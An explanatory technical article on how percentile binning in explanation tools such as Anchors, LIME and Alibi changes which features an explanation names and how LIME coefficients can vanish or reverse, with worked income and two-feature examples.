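# Percentile binning in explanations of machine learning models: how the choice of bins changes what a model appears to use

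## What is percentile binning, and where does it enter an explanation?

Percentile binning divides a numeric variable, such as income or age, into a few ranges by cutting it at chosen percentiles of a data sample. Many tools that explain machine learning predictions make these cuts first, then express the explanation in terms of the ranges.

A bank uses a model to screen loan applications. Someone with an income of 82 (in thousands) applies, the model's output is "approve", and an explanation tool gives the reason as "if income is above 75, approve". The model's output may switch from "reject" to "approve" at 75, as the applicant would probably assume. But 75 may also just be the value that separates the top quarter of incomes in the tool's data sample from the rest. A model that approves everyone above 50 could lead the tool to give the same rule, if the tool had a cut at 75 and none at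 50.

Tools of this kind treat the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without needing to know how it works inside. Their explanations are also local, meaning that each one covers a single prediction and inputs similar to the one that produced it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the usual reason for explaining locally, which is that a model too complex to explain as a whole may still behave simply around one input.

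The loan explanation is an if-then rule. The "if" part, called the antecedent, can hold one condition or several joined by "and". For a model trained on loans from the website Lending Club, Ribeiro and colleagues obtained the rule that a loan is bad if the FICO credit score is 649 or less. Under a second rule, which has two conditions, a loan is good if the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. The paper gives these numbers without explaining how they were set.

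### Cutting a column into bins

An explainer computes its bin edges from a sample called the reference data, usually the model's training data or part of it. Percentile binning with evenly spaced percentiles puts about the same number of rows into each bin. For example, edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles give four quartile bins. Equal-width binning divides the range of values into intervals of equal width, regardless of how many rows fall into each.

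Percentile binning and equal-width binning produce different bins when data are skewed, as incomes usually are. Take ten applicants with incomes of 20, 24, 28, 32, 38, 42, 60, 80, 120 and 300. The 25th percentile is 29, a quarter of the way from the third value to the fourth. The 50th is 40, halfway between the fifth and the sixth, and the 75th is 75, three quarters of the way from the seventh to the eighth. Equal-width binning uses only the smallest and largest values. The range is 280, so each of four bins is 70 wide.

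| | Percentile bins | Equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 29, 40, 75 | 90, 160, 230 |
| Lowest bin | 20, 24, 28 | 20, 24, 28, 32, 38, 42, 60, 80 |
| Second bin | 32, 38 | 120 |
| Third bin | 42, 60 | (empty) |
| Highest bin | 80, 120, 300 | 300 |

The applicant with an income of 82 falls in the highest percentile bin but the lowest equal-width bin. For the same model and the same applicant, a tool can therefore write "income above 75" if it uses percentile bins, but the tightest condition it can put on income with equal-width bins is "90 or less".

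Extreme values affect percentile edges less than equal-width edges. If the largest income were 3,000 instead of 300, the percentile edges would not change, but the first equal-width edge would rise to 765 and nine of the ten applicants would share one bin. However, percentile bins differ greatly in width. In this example, incomes of 76 and 300 fall into the same bin, even though a bin edge separates 74 from 76.

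Repeated values cause a different problem by reducing the number of bins. Suppose the same ten people work 20, 35, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, 45 and 60 hours a week. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are all 40, so the three requested edges become one. The column then has two bins instead of four, with eight people at 40 hours or less and two above. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.discretizer*, part of an open-source Python library for monitoring models, shows the usual treatment, which is to compute the percentiles and then delete duplicate edges. The documentation of Orange, a data-mining package, warns that a column may get fewer bins than requested when it has fewer distinct values than bins. With plain percentiles, this can happen even when there are enough distinct values, since the hours column has five and still ends up with two bins. Someone who asks for ten bins on every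 column may therefore get ten on income and two or three on hours worked.

With several features, the bins combine into cells, each made up of one bin from every feature, for example "income above 75 and hours at most 40".

### Anchors, LIME and SHAP

The Anchors method searches for a rule, called an anchor, that holds for the explained input and under which the model's prediction stays the same with high probability. The precision of a rule *A* is the probability that the model *f* gives the same prediction for a random input *z* that satisfies *A* as for the explained input *x*, that is, *f(z) = f(x)*. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, so "income above 75" has a coverage of 0.3 among the ten applicants above. Among rules that are precise enough, the search looks for the one with the largest coverage.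 To test a rule on tabular data, the method keeps the rule's conditions fixed and draws the other features from real rows.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME explains a complex model's prediction for an input by fitting a simple model, called the surrogate, to the complex model's behaviour near that input. It generates artificial inputs, collects the complex model's predictions for them, and fits a linear surrogate that counts nearby inputs more heavily. With binning switched on, the surrogate uses yes-or-no conditions such as "income lies in the same bin as this applicant's income". The weight on each condition is its LIME coefficient, and the explanation is a short list of conditions with their weights.

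SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature an attribution, a number that measures how much the feature contributed to one prediction. Attributions are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change a feature makes when it joins different groups of other features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studied KernelSHAP, a version that works on any model. KernelSHAP fills in features missing from a group with values from a background dataset and estimates the attributions by weighted least squares. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the background data. KernelSHAP does not bin features itself, so it gives an attribution to "income", whereas LIME gives one to "income above 75". Binning can therefore affect KernelSHAP only through the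 data it is given.

### Three places where bins can enter

A data engineer can bin a column before the model receives it. If this happens before training, the bin edges become part of what the model can learn. A model that receives only "above 75" cannot treat an income of 76 differently from one of 300, so a rule with 75 in it describes a real property of the model. Binning can also happen after training, which Patel tested on UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, froze it, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin. With three percentile bins, everyone in the top bin, which ran from 44 to 90, became 67. With three equal-width bins, everyone under 41.3 became 29.2. Because the frozen forest received different ages, its predictions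 could change along with the explanations.

The explainer can also bin feature values while the model still receives the exact ones. Alibi, an explanation library from the software company Seldon, does this in its implementation of Anchors. *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* shows that the program keeps an exact copy and a binned copy of the rows it samples. It sends the exact copy to the model and uses the binned copy to check which conditions hold. The bins therefore determine which conditions an explanation can use, but they don't change the model or its predictions.

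LIME loses more detail at this point, because its surrogate receives only whether a value falls in the same bin as the value being explained. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, give the example of a feature with bin edges at 5 and 7 and an explained value of 6.5. Every value from 5 up to 7 becomes 1 and every other value becomes 0. This removes differences within the bin and the difference between the bins on either side. In the income example, if the explained applicant earns 50, incomes of 20 and 300 both become 0. The model may reject an applicant earning 20 and approve one earning 300, but the surrogate receives the same input for both on this feature.

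Finally, binning affects the wording of the finished rule. Alibi's code builds this text from the bin names. If the search selects "income above 29" and "income at most 75", the program merges them and prints "29 < income <= 75". This step doesn't change the model or the rule's precision or coverage, but rounding can make the text misleading. The code of Seldon's monitoring library prints edges to two decimals, so a bin between interest rates of 0.0312 and 0.0349 would appear as "0.03 < rate <= 0.03", which no number satisfies. The same code puts a value that equals an edge in the lower bin, so an applicant earning exactly 75 would fail the condition "above 75".

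Bins can enter at several of these places at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. For this reason, Patel switched off LIME's own binning in the main comparison. Otherwise, LIME would have divided age into quartile bins even in the condition meant to have no bins.

### What the main libraries do by default

Most users never choose their bins. According to its documentation, the Python version of LIME defaults to `discretize_continuous=True` and `discretizer='quartile'`, so every numeric feature gets quartile bins unless the user chooses otherwise. The alternatives are deciles (ten percentile bins), an entropy-based method, and a custom routine. The R version also sorts numeric features into four quantile bins by default, according to its reference page at Data Imaginist, and has an option to space the bins evenly over the feature's range instead.

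Alibi also uses quartiles by default. Seldon's *alibi.utils.discretizer* gives the default percentiles as 25, 50 and 75, and *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* lists the same three for the Anchors explainer. Alibi's user guide could give a different impression because it mentions deciles as its example of quantile bins, but its sample code passes the quartiles.

A wrapper around a library can change the default binning setting without any sign of it in the explanation. KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* calls the Python version of LIME but turns binning off unless the user's configuration turns it on. If a report states only "LIME with default settings", readers can't tell whether the explanation used bins. To reproduce an explanation, they need the percentiles and the reference data as well as the name of the tool.

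### Why designers bin at all

The first reason for binning is readability. Sokol and Flach observe that people think in terms like "high sugar content", not "70g of sugar per 100g of a product". An explanation built on the exact value would also put a product with no sugar and one made entirely of sugar in the same group, "not 70g". Seldon's Alibi guide, *Anchors*, likewise states that binning is meant to make continuous features more interpretable. In a list of planned improvements on GitHub, a LIME developer called discretized data "definitely more interpretable" but asked for better alternatives to it.

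There is less direct evidence for this than the agreement suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students, all with some machine learning coursework, to predict a model's output on new cases after seeing explanations. On the Adult data, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the cases they chose to answer and took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 68.3% and 28.5 seconds for one LIME explanation. After a second explanation, anchors no longer had an accuracy advantage (87.4% against 89.9% for LIME), but students still predicted much faster with them. The study compared rules with weighted lists, not binned explanations with unbinned ones, so it is better evidence for short rules than for bins.

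Coverage is the stronger argument for binning. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule matching the explained input exactly is always a valid anchor but nearly useless, because it applies to almost nothing else. "If income is 82, approve" covers none of the ten applicants above, while "if income is above 75, approve" covers three. In Sokol and Flach's account, a LIME-style explanation also applies to every input in the same cell formed by the bins, so two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds can receive the same reasons.

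The main reason to use percentile bins is convenience. Sokol and Flach note that software can compute quantile bins for any dataset without human guidance, whereas a person usually has to choose ranges that mean something to a particular audience. Percentile bins show where a value ranks in the reference data. An income in the top quarter among a bank's past applicants may not be one that anyone would call high, and the same income could fall into a different bin at another bank. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists among the limitations of Anchors that cutting continuous features into bins can lose information and "create arbitrary thresholds".

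Binning can also leave the Anchors search without a rule that meets the required precision. With exact values, the search can always fall back on the rule that matches the input completely, but with bins even the most specific rule covers a whole cell, and the model's prediction may vary inside it. Seldon's documentation for Alibi includes a warning about this problem with quantile bins. When it occurs, Alibi returns the rule with the highest coverage, even though its precision is below the target.

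## How does an anchor rule depend on where the bins are cut?

When no bin edge lies where a model's prediction changes, the Anchors search must use an edge elsewhere or a different feature. Which one it uses depends on the precision it must reach and the order in which it compares candidate rules.

### The formal definition

The precision and coverage of a rule *A* both depend on a distribution *D* of test inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage, cov(*A*), over all of *D* and precision, prec(*A*), over *D(z|A)*, which is *D* limited to inputs that satisfy the rule.

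Nobody can compute the exact precision without running the model on every possible input. The method therefore allows a small chance of error, δ, in deciding whether a rule reaches the precision threshold τ. Among the rules that hold for the explained input *x*, it looks for the one that solves

maximise cov(*A*) subject to P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

This definition requires only that a set of conditions be enough to produce the prediction, and several sets can be enough for the same prediction. It has no term for bins or for whether the model uses a feature.

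### How bin edges become conditions

The 2018 paper does not specify how to turn a numeric value into a condition. Its examples include one-sided conditions ("work hours > 45") and intervals ("28 < age ≤ 37").

Most written accounts describe conditions as bin membership. Goerke and Lang's chapter on Anchors in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a search that starts with one candidate per feature and uses each feature at most once. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) defines a condition as one feature having one specific value, which for a binned column means being in the same bin as the explained value. Seldon's Alibi guide likewise describes the features in a candidate rule as staying in the same category or bin.

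Alibi's code instead creates a one-sided condition for every bin edge, either "above" or "at most", whichever is true of the explained value. With the income edges from the earlier example (29, 40 and 75), an applicant earning 82 has the conditions "above 29", "above 40" and "above 75". An applicant earning 50 has "above 29", "above 40" and "at most 75". A feature with *k* bins therefore contributes *k* − 1 conditions.

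Whether a rule uses a one-sided condition or bin membership affects both its precision and its coverage. For the applicant earning 50, the one-sided condition "above 40" covers half of the reference data. Bin membership would limit the rule to incomes between 40 and 75, about a quarter of the data.

### Drawing inputs that satisfy a rule

To estimate the precision of the rule "income above 40", the program needs test inputs with incomes above 40. Alibi's code takes random rows from the training data, replaces the values of the features in the rule with values from training rows that satisfy it, and leaves the other features unchanged. If a rule contains several features and enough training rows satisfy the whole rule, the code copies the values of those features together from one row. Otherwise it fills in some of them separately.

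Values inside a bin therefore follow the data. With the ten applicants from the earlier example, the program would test "income above 40" only on incomes of 42, 60, 80, 120 and 300, each equally often. If a model approves only incomes of 79 or more, the rule "income above 75" would have a precision of 1, because no applicant earns between 75 and 79. The code draws values uniformly only if no training row lies in the required bins, and it then draws from the feature's whole range rather than from the bin. This doesn't normally happen with percentile bins, because each contains some of the rows that set its edges.

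Overwriting also breaks the connection between the features in the rule and the rest of the row. A test input may combine an income of 300 with the age and occupation of someone who earns 20. If the features are strongly related, the estimated precision can differ from the precision among real applicants.

### Estimating precision with a bandit method

Each test input requires one run of the model, and the search has many candidate conditions to test. Twelve numeric features give 36 one-sided conditions with quartile bins and 108 with ten bins, before the search combines any of them. Yu and colleagues observe that Anchors spends most of its running time on sampling. In their tests, Anchors took 8.5 seconds on average to explain one income prediction made by a random forest.

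Anchors reduces the number of model runs by treating the comparison of candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines ("arms") in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is an arm. To play it, the program draws an input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it. The play scores 1 if the prediction matches the one for *x* and 0 otherwise. The average score is the rule's estimated precision.

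The specific method, KL-LUCB, keeps a confidence interval around each estimate. If *n* plays give an estimate *p*, the interval contains every value *q* for which *n* × KL(*p*, *q*) ≤ β. The number β grows as the allowed error δ shrinks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

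At each step the program picks the rule with the highest estimated precision and the competing rule with the highest upper bound, and it draws more inputs for both. It stops once the competitor's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best available. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, while Alibi's defaults are 0.15 and 0.1. A misplaced bin edge can easily lower precision by 0.05 or 0.1, which is no more than either tolerance.

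A second test checks the chosen rule against the precision threshold, τ. In the paper, the lower bound of the interval has to exceed τ. Seldon's search code is more lenient and accepts a rule if its estimate is at least 0.95 and its lower bound is above 0.90. With Alibi's default settings, a rule passes after 22 samples if every sampled prediction agrees, but needs 138 if its estimate is exactly 0.95. A rule whose true precision is slightly below 0.95 can pass on one run and fail on the next.

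### Beam search and the choice by coverage

The search starts with single-condition rules, keeps the most precise ones, and adds one more condition to each in the next round. The beam width is the number of rules it keeps per round. Whenever a kept rule passes the precision test, the program compares its coverage with the best found so far. The program drops any candidate that covers no more than the current best, because adding a condition can never increase coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

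Coverage is used only to choose among rules that have already been kept for their precision. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten rules per round, but Alibi keeps one by default and, at that setting, never compares the coverage of two rules of the same length. Yu and colleagues instead describe a search that returns the rule with the greatest coverage among all candidates in the round that are precise enough. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), had no coverage step. It looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, on the grounds that short rules take less effort to read and usually cover more.

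### One model, three sets of bins

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Its output is "yes" if A is above 50 or B is above 60. The explained input is A = 55 and B = 65, so both parts of the "or" are true. The precision threshold is 0.95. The output is "yes" for 70% of all inputs, so the rule needs at least one condition.

With four bins, the edges on both features are 25, 50 and 75. The condition "A above 50" guarantees a "yes", so its precision is 1. The closest condition for B is "B above 50". Of the inputs that satisfy it, 80% have B above 60 and get a "yes" whatever A is. The remaining 20% get a "yes" only if A is above 50, which is true half the time. The precision of "B above 50" is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is too low to pass, so the search returns "A above 50".

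With five bins, the edges are 20, 40, 60 and 80. B's threshold is now at an edge, but A's is not. The input being explained has an A of 55, so "A above 60" is not available, and the best condition on A is "A above 40". Five sixths of the inputs that satisfy it have A above 50. In the other sixth, B is above 60 with probability 0.4, so the precision is 5/6 + 1/6 × 0.4 = 0.9. The condition "B above 60" has a precision of 1, and the search returns it.

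With ten bins, both thresholds fall on bin edges and both conditions pass. "A above 50" covers half of all inputs and "B above 60" covers 40%, so the anchor rule uses A.

| Bins | Most precise condition on A | Most precise condition on B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 50 (precision 1, coverage 0.5) | above 50 (precision 0.9, coverage 0.5) | A above 50 |
| 5 | above 40 (precision 0.9, coverage 0.6) | above 60 (precision 1, coverage 0.4) | B above 60 |
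| 10 | above 50 (precision 1, coverage 0.5) | above 60 (precision 1, coverage 0.4) | A above 50 |

Combining conditions does not change these results. With five bins, for example, "A above 40 and B above 40" has a precision of only 0.94 and covers less than "B above 60".

The ten-bin result assumes a beam wide enough to keep both conditions. Alibi's default beam keeps only one, and both have a precision of 1, so the program may keep "B above 60" without comparing their coverage. The search then ends, since every extension of that rule covers less. The 2016 version of the method would also have produced a tie, because both rules have one condition.

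All the rules in the table are true. Every input with A above 50 gets a "yes", as does every input with B above 60, and these thresholds are the model's own. But neither rule is evidence that the model ignores the other feature. For an input with A = 30 and B = 65, the "yes" depends entirely on B, which is consistent with the rule "A above 50".

Goerke and Lang illustrate anchors with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Their rule is that a woman in first class survives (precision 97%), and they write that the result "shows which attributes were taken into account by the model". In the A-or-B example, the same reading would lead someone with four bins to conclude that the model uses A, and someone with five bins to conclude that it uses B. The Titanic rule supports only the claim that being a woman in first class was enough for the prediction in 97% of the sampled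 cases. The model may also use age or ticket price.

The rule contains A with four bins, B with five and A again with ten. An analyst who checked the explanation by comparing only four and ten bins would see the same rule twice and could wrongly conclude that the number of bins doesn't affect it.

Conditions based on bin membership lead to the same switch, with lower precision for the feature that isn't chosen. With four bins, "B between 50 and 75" has a precision of 0.8, and with five bins, "A between 40 and 60" has 0.7. With ten bins, "A between 50 and 60" and "B between 60 and 70" both have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1, so coverage can't separate them either. Percentile binning produces ties in coverage because each bin holds about the same number of rows on every feature. One-sided conditions also tie when two features are cut at the same percentile. For example, "above the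 median" covers half of the rows for any feature. Alibi estimates coverage from 10,000 randomly drawn rows, so if a wide beam keeps two such conditions and both pass, sampling noise determines which feature the explanation contains.

### How the precision threshold interacts with bin width

How far from the model's threshold can a bin edge be before the rule fails? Take a condition "above *e*" for a model whose prediction changes at a somewhat higher value *t*. Let *c* be the share of rows above *t*, and *g* the share in the gap between *e* and *t*. Let *q* be the proportion of rows in the gap that get a different prediction from the explained input. If all rows above *t* get the same prediction as the explained input, the precision is

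prec = 1 − *qg*/(*c* + *g*)

For "A above 40", *c* is 0.5, *g* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.6, which gives a precision of 0.9 as before. Requiring a precision of 0.95 limits the gap to *g* ≤ 0.05*c*/(*q* − 0.05), or about 4.5% of the rows in this example. An edge at 46 would pass, but an edge at 45 would just miss, with a precision of 0.945. An edge is guaranteed to fall that close only if each bin holds less than about 4.5% of the rows, which takes at least 22 bins. Quartile bins hold 25% each, so whether a feature can appear in a rule by itself depends largely on whether an edge happens to fall close enough.

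The allowed gap gets smaller when the prediction is rare. If a model uses only income and approves the top 10%, the gap can be at most about 0.5% of the rows. With quartile bins, the highest edge is the 75th percentile, and "above the 75th percentile" has a precision of only 0.4. Ten bins work because they have an edge at the 90th percentile, exactly where the model's cutoff is. But if the model approves the top 12%, an approved applicant at the 89th percentile has no valid rule with ten bins either. The rule "above the 80th percentile" covers that applicant, but its precision is only 0.6.

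An edge past the model's threshold causes a milder problem. For a model that approves incomes above 50, the rule "income above 75" is perfectly precise but covers fewer people than it could. However, it can only explain decisions about applicants who earn more than 75. Badly placed edges therefore affect explanations most when the input lies just past the model's threshold, and people often want such cases explained.

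Sometimes no rule reaches the required precision. If the input in the A-or-B example is A = 45 and B = 62, the "yes" comes from B alone. With quartile bins, the most precise rule available is "A above 25 and B above 50", which has a precision of 0.933. According to Seldon's documentation, the search then falls back to the rule with the highest coverage, but the code selects the candidate with the highest estimated precision and logs a warning. For this input, the fallback would be the rule above, even though the model uses neither of its thresholds and A plays no part in this prediction. With five bins, the search would find "B above 60", which has a precision of 1.

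Lowering the precision threshold lets more rules pass, but it can also change the feature in the chosen rule. For the original input, A = 55 and B = 65, with five bins and a wide beam, a threshold of 0.95 gives the rule "B above 60". At 0.85, "A above 40" also passes and is chosen because it covers 60% of inputs instead of 40%. The model and the bins are the same, but the lower threshold has replaced a correct cutoff on B with an incorrect one on A.

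### Why finer bins cost coverage

Each of *k* percentile bins holds about 1/*k* of the rows, so an anchor rule that requires one numeric feature to fall in a particular bin covers about 25% of rows with quartile bins and 10% with ten bins. A rule with such conditions on two independent features covers about 6% and 1%, respectively. The model's prediction is less likely to change within a narrow bin, which helps precision, but the rule applies to fewer other inputs.

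One-sided conditions don't have to lose coverage in this way. Going from five bins to ten keeps all the old edges and adds new ones, so every earlier rule is still available. In the A-or-B example, this step raised the returned rule's coverage from 0.4 to 0.5. Going from four bins to five moves all the edges instead, and coverage fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

The loss with one-sided conditions comes from the search, which ranks by precision before comparing coverage. With 100 bins, there is an edge at every whole number, and the ten conditions from "A above 50" to "A above 54" and from "B above 60" to "B above 64" have a precision of exactly 1. A beam of one may keep any of them. If it keeps "B above 64", the explanation covers 36% of inputs, although "A above 46" also passes the threshold and covers 54%. A beam of ten could keep only these ten conditions and also miss "A above 46".

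A search that compared every rule would return "A above 46", which isn't the model's threshold either. The method maximises coverage, so it selects the loosest condition that meets the precision threshold. With that threshold at 0.95, the condition covers a few inputs for which the output is "no". As the bins get finer, the best threshold on A approaches 45.5, not 50. Finer bins remove only the error from badly placed edges, so the error that the precision threshold allows remains.

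### What the documentation and textbook recommend

The most specific advice is in a warning in Alibi's search code, which suggests adding more bins through the `disc_perc` setting, the list of percentiles at which Alibi cuts, but notes that this may not help with some distributions, such as skewed ones. One reason is repeated values, which also left the hours column with two bins. If investment income is zero for 95% of people, four bins and ten bins both produce a single edge at zero, so there is no edge near 5,000 even if the model's prediction changes there. The user would have to add percentiles above the 95th, which Alibi allows because `disc_perc` accepts any list of percentiles, evenly spaced or not.

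The Alan Turing Institute lists the risk of finding no rule under a strict precision requirement separately from the problems of binning, but the choice of bins can affect that risk. The input with A = 45 and B = 62 has no valid rule with quartile bins at a precision threshold of 0.95, but it gets one if the user lowers the threshold to 0.93 or switches to five bins.

Goerke and Lang accept the coverage argument for binning but warn that careless discretisation can "blur decision boundaries". They say that no technique is best for all data, so users should get to know their data before choosing one. They follow this advice in their own example, which explains a random forest that predicts whether bicycle rentals are above or below trend. They set the cuts by hand, using round values such as 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 for one feature, and required a precision of 0.9 instead of 0.95. Running the same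 model through Alibi with its default settings would involve different thresholds and a higher precision requirement, so it could produce different rules.

These accounts cover bins that are too coarse for a precise rule or that blur a boundary. None mentions that changing the number of bins can put a different feature in the rule. This is harder to notice because a failed search produces a warning and a precision below the target, while "A above 50" and "B above 60" both have a precision of 1.

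## Why can a different number of bins erase or reverse a feature's weight?

An anchor rule leaves out most features, so changing the bins can put a different feature in the rule. LIME's surrogate has a coefficient for every feature before the program shortens the list for display. Changing the bins changes these coefficients, and the coefficient of a feature that the model relies on heavily can become zero or change sign.

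### How LIME explains one row of a table

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for numeric data and closely follows the program's code. The procedure uses *p* bins per feature and has seven steps.

1. Cut each feature at evenly spaced percentiles of the reference data (quartiles by default, so *p* = 4). Record the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
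2. To create a test input, pick one bin on each feature at random, with equal chances.
3. Draw a value inside each chosen bin from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. Mark a feature 1 if its chosen bin also contains the explained input's value, and 0 otherwise.
5. Run the model on the drawn values and record its output. For a classifier, this is the probability of one class.
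6. Give the test input a weight that falls with the number of 0s.
7. After creating 5,000 test inputs, fit a linear surrogate that predicts the model's output from the 1s and 0s. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose the income edges are 29, 40 and 75, as in the earlier example, and the applicant whose prediction is being explained earns 82, which is in the top bin. One test input might get the second bin and an income of 35, which the program marks 0. Another might get the top bin and an income of 240, which the program marks 1.

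The weight in step 6 is exp(−*m*/(2ν²)), where *m* is the number of features marked 0 and ν is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall. LIME's documentation gives a default bandwidth of 0.75 × √*d* for *d* features. With ten features, a test input with three 0s has a weight of 0.77, and one with ten 0s still has 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg use √(0.75*d*), which is about 15% wider. The weight doesn't depend on how far apart two values of a feature are. For the applicant earning 82, an income of 240 counts as a match and an income of 74 doesn't.

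According to Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, the R version instead picks a random bin and then draws uniformly between the bin's edges. Both versions draw each feature separately, so, as with Anchors, a test input can combine values that never occur together in the reference data.

Step 7 uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty has virtually no effect with 5,000 test inputs. The program then displays at most ten features by default, so in a table with many columns, a feature with a coefficient near zero will usually be missing from the explanation.

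### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of test inputs grows. The theorem assumes that the model's output is bounded, that there is no ridge penalty, and that the explained input lies within the range of the bins. For feature *j*, the fixed value is

β_j = c^(−d) × { p²c²/(pc − 1) × E[π z_j f(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) × E[π f(x)] }

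where *x* is a random test input, *f(x)* is the model's output for it, π is its weight, *z_j* is its mark on feature *j*, and E is the average over test inputs. The constant *c* equals 1/*p* + (1 − 1/*p*) × exp(−1/(2ν²)).

With a wide bandwidth, every weight is close to 1 and so is *c*. The formula then becomes

β_j = p/(p − 1) × (average output in the input's bin − average output overall)

The factor *p*/(*p* − 1) corrects for an overlap. The overall average includes the input's own bin, which holds 1/*p* of the test inputs. Taking that bin out leaves an even simpler form:

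β_j = average output in the input's bin − average output in all the other bins

The full formula rearranges to the same difference at any bandwidth, with weighted averages in place of plain ones. The bins therefore determine which two groups of test inputs LIME compares. Using more bins narrows the first group and moves the inputs it loses into the second.

The theorem guarantees little at the sample size people use. For ten features and quartile bins, it requires more than 10¹⁶ test inputs, but LIME draws 5,000 by default. Experiments provide better evidence for the formula. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with this default on linear models with ten and twenty features, and the coefficients were centred on the values the formula predicts. The formula also matched their results for decision trees and for models built from Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps around chosen points.

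### A linear model whose weights vanish

Suppose the model is linear, so that its output is a sum of terms λ_j × x_j, where λ_j is the slope for feature *j*. LIME draws the features independently, so the other features add the same average amount to both sides of the subtraction and cancel out. This leaves

β_j = λ_j × 1/(p − 1) × Σ_b (μ_in − μ_b)

where μ_b is the mean of the values drawn in bin *b*, μ_in is the mean for the input's bin, and the sum runs over all *p* bins. The bandwidth has disappeared, because all the bins on feature *j* other than the input's own carry the same weight.

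Suppose a feature has a slope of 1 and values spread uniformly from −10 to 10, so that each bin's mean is its midpoint, and the input's value is 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose midpoint is 2.5. The other midpoints (−7.5, −2.5 and 7.5) average −0.83, and the coefficient is the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose midpoint is 0. The other midpoints (−8, −4, 4 and 8) also average 0, so the coefficient is 0.

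| Number of bins | Bin containing 1 | Midpoint | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | −3.33 to 3.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 3.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 0.91 to 2.73 | 1.82 | 2 |

With an odd number of bins, one bin straddles the centre. With three, five, seven or nine bins, this central bin contains the value 1, and the coefficient is zero. With eleven bins, the central bin is too narrow to include 1, so the value falls in the next bin up, and the coefficient is larger than it was with ten bins.

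KernelSHAP gives a feature of a linear model the attribution slope × (value − mean), which is 1 here. LIME's coefficient approaches 1 as the bins get narrower, but with six bins or fewer it ranges from 0 to 10. All of these coefficients are calculated correctly. With two bins, the output averages 5 in the upper half of the feature's range and −5 in the lower half, a difference of 10. But that difference describes the whole upper half, and someone reading the explanation wants to know about the value 1.

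Cancellation can also change which feature appears most important. Suppose feature A has a slope of 100 and a value of 1, while feature B has a slope of 1 and a value of 9, and both features are spread uniformly from −10 to 10. A adds 100 to the output and B adds 9. With four bins, LIME's coefficients are 333 for A and 10 for B. With five bins, A's coefficient drops to 0 while B's stays at 10, so B ranks first.

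Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features and reference data drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 for each feature. They ran LIME on the same central input 100 times with four bins and 100 times with five. The coefficients were clearly non-zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five, as the formula predicts. They consider this a bad property because changing the binning should not remove meaningful features from an explanation.

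Along with the coefficients, LIME returns R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. If every coefficient is near zero, R² must be near zero too, so the failure is detectable. But if the effects of only one of ten features cancel out, R² can still look normal.

Quartile bins avoid exact cancellation when a feature's distribution is symmetric, because no bin straddles the centre, but cancellation can still occur when the distribution is skewed. In an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the values between the median and the 75th percentile have exactly the same average as the whole distribution. In a linear model, LIME's default setting therefore gives such a feature a coefficient close to zero for a quarter of all inputs, however steep the slope. The coefficient isn't exactly zero, because the normal distributions in step 3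 shift the bin means slightly.

### How the sign reverses

With four bins, moving the input in the example from 1 to −1 changes its bin from "0 to 5" to "−5 to 0". The bin's midpoint becomes −2.5 and the coefficient goes from 3.33 to −3.33. Moving the input from 0.01 to −0.01 has the same effect, changing the coefficient by 6.67 even though the model's output changes by only 0.02.

A negative LIME coefficient at −1 is reasonable, and KernelSHAP's attribution is also negative there. The coefficient means that the output is lower on average in this bin than in the other bins. Readers could easily misread it to mean that raising the feature would lower the output. The two methods differ at the bin's edge, where KernelSHAP's attribution passes gradually through zero and LIME's coefficient jumps.

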